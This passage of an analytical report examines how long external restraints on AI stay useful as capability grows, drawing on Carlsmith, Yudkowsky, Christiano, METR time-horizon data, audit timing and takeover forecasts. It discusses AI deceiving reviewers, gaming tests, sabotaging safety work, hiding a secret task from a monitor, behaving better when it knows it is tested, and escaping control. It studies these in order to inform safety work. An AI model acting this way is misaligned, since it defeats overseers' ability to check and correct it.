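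This is a good answer to anyone who counts only calendar months, but it depends on the two kinds of help arriving at about the same time. Carlsmith worries that AI may learn to do capability research much earlier. A contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that developers would have to stop at AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than humans, and that otherwise even gradual progress might end in a jump to superintelligence.

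### Telling good safety work from plausible mistakes

Restrained AI could produce a lot of safety research that helps little because nobody can tell which parts are right. This could happen even if the AI isn't hostile. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith points out that an AI may learn to tell reviewers what they want to hear, or to cheat on their tests.

Generating more proposals doesn't make the accepted ones more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound. Reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the rest, so they accept 45 sound proposals and 95 bad ones. With ten times as many proposals, still only about a third of the accepted ones would be sound. If the reviewers accepted only 1 per cent of the bad proposals, more than four-fifths of the accepted ones would be sound.

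Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't inspect a powerful AI's plan and work out all its real-world consequences. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field, and so too weak for a pivotal act. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

People who disagree about whether answers are usually easy to check could both be right about different problems. A computer can check a long proof that no human could have found, but nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next century. In the comments on *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, one participant found it funny that so many smart people disagreed about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Another thought that people could test this, but that it would take a lot of work, partly because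 it would require many detailed investigations. That difficulty counts slightly against the view that checking is easy.

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. Some research produces a clear score, such as how often a model cheats on a task. Most science also depends on experiments that need interpretation, and people have a good record of judging those. People judge what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, mostly by thinking and arguing, and the arguments can last for centuries. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and experts already disagree about which human work in the field is good.

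Carlsmith proposes starting with work that experiments can test. If AI systems can do research as well as the best human experts, they could run many experiments on ways of checking AI's work, including its conceptual work. People could then use the best methods to judge research that no experiment can settle directly. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build such systems without major conceptual advances that can't be tested, though he doesn't rule out needing some.

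The aim is fairly modest, because the AI only has to match top experts, not be superintelligent. If humans could eventually have solved the problem unaided, they must be able to recognise good work at roughly that level. Comparing the AI to human experts is a little generous to it, since researchers usually have some reason to believe a human colleague is honestly trying. Businesses will need to solve similar problems before they can trust AI with drug research or company strategy, so they should do much of this work anyway. But Carlsmith warns that it could come too late, after AI has already sped up work on capabilities.

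Experiments on weak systems may also miss the most serious problems. Yudkowsky argues that many will appear only in more capable AI, perhaps several at once after a sharp gain in capability. He uses deliberate deception as an example and, lacking better information, assumes it emerges about halfway through the order in which these problems appear. About half of the problems would then first appear after AI could deceive the people studying it.

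Christiano thinks people can study deception in advance. In his view, solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, and failing to solve it would doom them regardless of those problems. He also thinks developers don't have to leap from weak AI to strong AI, because they can keep training and correcting a system as it improves. Like his earlier case for testing and repair, this reply depends much more on the continuity of progress than on its speed.

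An AI with bad goals might do good commercial work while deliberately doing poor safety work. Carlsmith says that using such a system should scare people, and that they should look for another plan first. If they do use one, it should be only for research they can check very thoroughly, and only until they have AI they can trust. Conceptual research would be a poor choice because it is the hardest to check.

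Critics whom Carlsmith quotes say this approach gets the order wrong, because people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on AI for alignment. Carlsmith says MIRI's leaders would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, so that smarter humans can solve alignment. That could take a long time, so it would probably require a long worldwide pause. Carlsmith supports careful work on human enhancement but thinks it unwise to count on such a pause.

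### When the ceiling rises

The basic window formula assumes a fixed ceiling, so it needs another term if restrained AI helps people to improve their restraints. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and the ceiling every E months, and call the ratio of the ceiling to the lower bound at the start the band. For E greater than D:

window = log₂(band) / (1/D − 1/E)

This calculation is the report's own, and none of these authors uses it. Each month, capability gains 1/D doublings on the lower bound while the ceiling rises by 1/E doublings, so the gap between capability and the ceiling closes at 1/D − 1/E doublings a month. With an eightfold band and capability doubling every four months, the window varies with E as follows.

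| How often the ceiling doubles | Length of the window |
|---|---|
| Never | 12 months |
| Every 16 months | 16 months |
| Every 8 months | 24 months |
| Every 6 months | 36 months |
| Every 5 months | 60 months |
| Every 4 months or faster | Capability never reaches the ceiling |

Improving the restraints a little faster helps most when they are already nearly keeping up with the AI. Shortening their doubling time from 16 months to 8 adds eight months to their useful life, while shortening it from 6 months to 5 adds two years.

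The formula also shows how far Christiano's argument about timing applies. If AI doubles the pace of both capability and safety work, so that D falls from 4 to 2 and E from 8 to 4, the window shrinks from 24 months to 12, but people and AI still get the same amount of safety work done. If the ceiling still takes eight months to double because it depends on laws or human reviewers, the window shrinks to 8 months. In a hard takeoff with capability doubling every day, a ceiling that doubled every eight months would extend a three-day window by only about 18 minutes.

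Delays in getting AI's help also shorten the window. If capability doubles every four months and the ceiling would double every eight months once AI began to help, each month of delay shortens the 24-month window by one month. If AI's help would instead double the ceiling every six months, each month of delay shortens the window by two months.

A pause can extend the window by more than the length of the pause. If developers stop raising capability for six months while the ceiling keeps doubling every eight months, the window grows by 12 months, because the gap between capability and the ceiling is wider when they resume. This supports Carlsmith's case for pausing in the sweet spot, as long as safety work doesn't slow down. It might slow down, because people would lack help from the more capable AI they had chosen not to build.

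A real ceiling is unlikely to rise as smoothly as the formula assumes, because new laws and secure data centres arrive all at once, often after years of work. Suppose the ceiling rises fourfold every 16 months, which is the same average rate as doubling every eight. Capability reaches the old ceiling in month 12, four months before the improvement arrives. The window is the same length as it would have been with no improvement, although the new restraint could have held the system if it had been ready in time.

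The ceiling may also stop rising. Carlsmith expects that restricting what a superintelligence can do will not be enough by itself, partly because effective restrictions would require superhuman oversight. If the ceiling kept pace with capability but stopped at 64 times the lower bound, the window would last 24 months instead of indefinitely. By then, people would need either AI whose goals they could trust or an agreement not to build more capable AI.

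Finally, each developer has its own ceiling. Suppose a careful company's ceiling doubles every eight months, which gives it 24 months of useful work from its AI. A rival six months behind progresses just as fast but never improves its restraints, so its AI can escape 12 months after it becomes useful, which is month 18 for the careful company. The careful company's last six months are then much less useful, unless it has shared its better restraints or used its AI to prepare the rest of the world for the escape.

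## Measured AI progress to late 2026 and the speed of human checks

How long external restraints stay useful depends on how quickly AI capability doubles, which people could only guess at for most of this dispute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published measurements of one kind of capability since March 2025. By November 2026, that capability was doubling about every 3.6 months, so an eightfold rise took just under 11 months. This is far slower than a hard takeoff, but some of the checks that governments have planned would take even longer.

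### What a time horizon measures

METR calls its measure the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and a task's length is how long a skilled human takes to do it. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

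chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. The AI usually works several times faster than the human.

Success on tasks near a model's time horizon is less random than a 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If restraints are similar, a system may reliably defeat one and reliably fail against another, and its average score would be little help in predicting either result.

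Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, put the best model's horizon at just under an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because models could already do nearly all the old ones. The doubling time has also shortened. The first three estimates below come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last from Kinniment and colleagues.

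| Period | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | 7 months | 21 months |
| 2024 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2025, to August | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| Late 2026 | 3.6 months | 11 months |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to just over four months of progress at the current pace. An error of this kind would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon, but not how long it then takes to reach a horizon eight times as long.

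However, doublings in time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than METR's chart suggests.

The trend is also uneven. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra thought this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which reached about five. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that gain would have taken nearly nine months. By Grace's method, the discontinuity was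 therefore about six months, far too small for AI Impacts to have counted.

But the 95 per cent range for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so the step could have been anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold, enough to skip an eightfold band completely. METR could not tell these cases apart with its tests at the time, which seriously limits the trend's use in judging whether a restraint will hold against the next model. November's 27 hours turned out to be close to Cotra's original forecast, though on different tasks.

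### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The shorter doubling time raises the issue of recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside and concluded that capability there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about the cause.

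A doubling sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be helping researchers by much more than that. Capability depends on algorithms and on computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

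speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiments)

If the computing power available for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

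Researchers may be getting ten days' work done in a day while capability advances only twice as fast. Experiments are limiting progress, as sceptics of a fast takeoff expected, but not enough to stop it accelerating. Overseers who review research by hand therefore face an increase in work closer to tenfold than twofold.

Perhaps Anthropic's progress sped up simply because it began training models to reason at length, as OpenAI had done earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series of short posts begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. No one credited AI coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and was about the same size. Such training would speed up progress only once, whereas a loop in which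 AI improves AI can keep speeding it up.

Tom Davidson, whose compute-centric model estimated a takeoff of about three years, took a middle position in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He became much more confident that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, but progress could still hit a bottleneck a little further on. Davidson added that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that "we can't handle that". If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, they would rise eightfold in about four to five months.

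OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a sharper acceleration. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to follow instructions and solve problems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February, it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

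The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this mostly shows OpenAI catching up. The company had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that arrived in March as the combined result of two years of research. After that, OpenAI could use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but isn't certain of it. If it is right, the break came from an overhang of the kind Yudkowsky described, but OpenAI used it up over five or six months and several models rather than overnight.

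Two broad indices of AI capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, a difference that loss doesn't capture. So when the rate of one measure changes sevenfold, what AI can do need not change by the same factor.

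### Which expectation the record fits

On the evidence so far, AI progress has been fast and fairly continuous. Useful systems have arrived every few months, each somewhat better than the last, and the pace is now roughly double the long-run trend METR first reported.

Christiano was most accurate about the order of events. He predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it, and Anthropic's systems seem to be at the mediocre stage. His economic test is still undecided because it depends on world output, not benchmarks.

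So far, Hanson has been right that no single project would leave all the others behind. OpenAI pulled ahead when it sped up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up when it sped up in 2025. His forecast that human-level AI was a long way off has fared much worse.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a steady trend should bend upwards once engineers benefit from their own products, and METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence for this. Measured progress is strong evidence against the assumption in *Creating Friendly AI* that a program without general intelligence might take off within hours. It is much weaker evidence against his later view that the explosion starts only when AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. Both he and Christiano could expect fairly smooth progress up to that point, so the measurements can't yet show who is right about what follows.

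### What the measurements leave out

METR measures time horizons on tasks that are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Some of those skills would help an AI escape, but a time horizon does not measure the ability to defeat restraints, and nobody knows what horizon a model would need to defeat any particular one. Two models with the same horizon could also differ greatly in how well they hide what they are doing.

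METR has studied that more directly, in an experiment summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). One AI worked on an ordinary task while also pursuing a hidden one, and another AI tried to catch it. The monitor's success rate depended on how strong it was relative to the AI it watched. This kind of restraint can therefore remain useful as AI capability rises, as long as developers have a trustworthy monitor that keeps pace with the system it watches. METR also reports that models are typically aware when people are testing them, and behave better as a result. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, much as Yudkowsky feared.

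Progress has also been uneven, which matters for the useful window. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does rate newer models' designs as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

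Designing tests and judging arguments are a large part of the safety work that Carlsmith hoped restrained AI would do. If AI gets good at writing code for better AI before it gets good at these tasks, it will help with capabilities before it helps with safety, which is the order Carlsmith worried about.

There is a similar gap in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

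A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved at the same pace as the benchmark, it would be only 18 months behind, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. This is good news for people who fear an early takeover, but it also raises the lower bound of the useful window, because a system that disappoints at messy work may also disappoint at safety research. Whether it raises the upper bound too depends on how messy a task escape is.

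### Reviews and audits

A measured doubling time can show how much AI changes while people are checking it. The Illinois audit law and a federal order on early access provide two examples.

The order, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). An Illinois law signed in July requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). By comparison, METR's own tests take at least one to two weeks per model.

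The table shows how much the longest time horizon would grow during each interval. The last column assumes that progress doubles in pace again.

| Check | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR evaluation, two weeks | 1.05 times | 1.09 times | 1.2 times |
| Early government access, 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Annual audit | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

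A 30-day review keeps up reasonably well in every column. The model under review will still be close to the frontier when the review ends, and what reviewers learn about it should mostly apply to its immediate successors. The larger weakness is that a review tied to release starts too late. Developers use their strongest models internally before they release them, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when one counts those models. Such a review can't help with a restraint that fails inside the company months before release.

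Annual audits can miss the entire window in which a restraint works. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a restraint that holds for an eightfold rise in time horizon has a window of 10.8 months, and about one such window in ten would pass without an audit. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, more than half would. If the 3.6-month trend held, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to about nine working weeks by the start of 2028, when the Illinois requirement begins, and to nearly two working years by the end of 2028.

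Yearly audits could still be useful, because an auditor can examine whether a developer tests every new model properly, and a good procedure goes out of date more slowly than a test result. But audits can't replace checks on the models themselves. People would have to repeat those checks every 3.6 months to keep the horizon from more than doubling in between, and more often if progress sped up.

Another approach is to tie the checks to capability instead of the calendar. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and none would cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Capability would then stay below the ceiling until the ceiling rose. The proposal would work at any takeoff speed if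 developers kept to it and chose the right measure.

Choosing the measure is difficult. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only the first stage of training, and models learn much of their skill at coding and science afterwards. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while its systems became considerably more capable.

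### Christiano's warning and the slower pace of institutions

Paul Christiano, the leading gradualist, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

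Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance over three years near 50 per cent if AI developers take no proactive steps. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI would be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Together, the one-year figures imply about a two-in-three chance that an AI with that power would not take over within the year, whether because of its goals, its restraints or a lack of time.

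These warnings don't establish that he has converted to Yudkowsky's view, though they sound like it. Even his slow takeoff was only a few years long. If AI became able to overthrow governments within a year, world output would probably not have doubled over four years first, so the takeoff would probably not count as slow by his test. But a one-in-three chance of that is about what he gave to a fast takeoff in his earlier forecast. He clearly expects takeoff sooner than he did before, which is a separate matter from how long it will last.

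He also has less confidence in learning by trial and repair. He expects better training methods to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Although he is a leading advocate of gradual takeoff, he now wants to restrain the takeoff by having developers stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise another country could steal them, and the original developer could no longer slow down even if its own AI was going wrong.

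In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower transformation. They agree that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they do not assume that automated research ends in superintelligence. They point to a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results and Naam's comparison both support this observation.

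Their view fits the economy better than it fits a laboratory. A hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but an AI that can defeat its restraints could do so before then. Slow institutions can also shorten the useful life of restraints, since those that depend on new laws or trained auditors improve only as fast as people can pass the laws and train the auditors.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Greater resilience could help external restraints hold against more capable AI from every developer, including careless ones, because an escaped system would have less to exploit. But the three writers also say such changes take time, so the case for starting early is strong even if they are right that AI's effects will be gradual.
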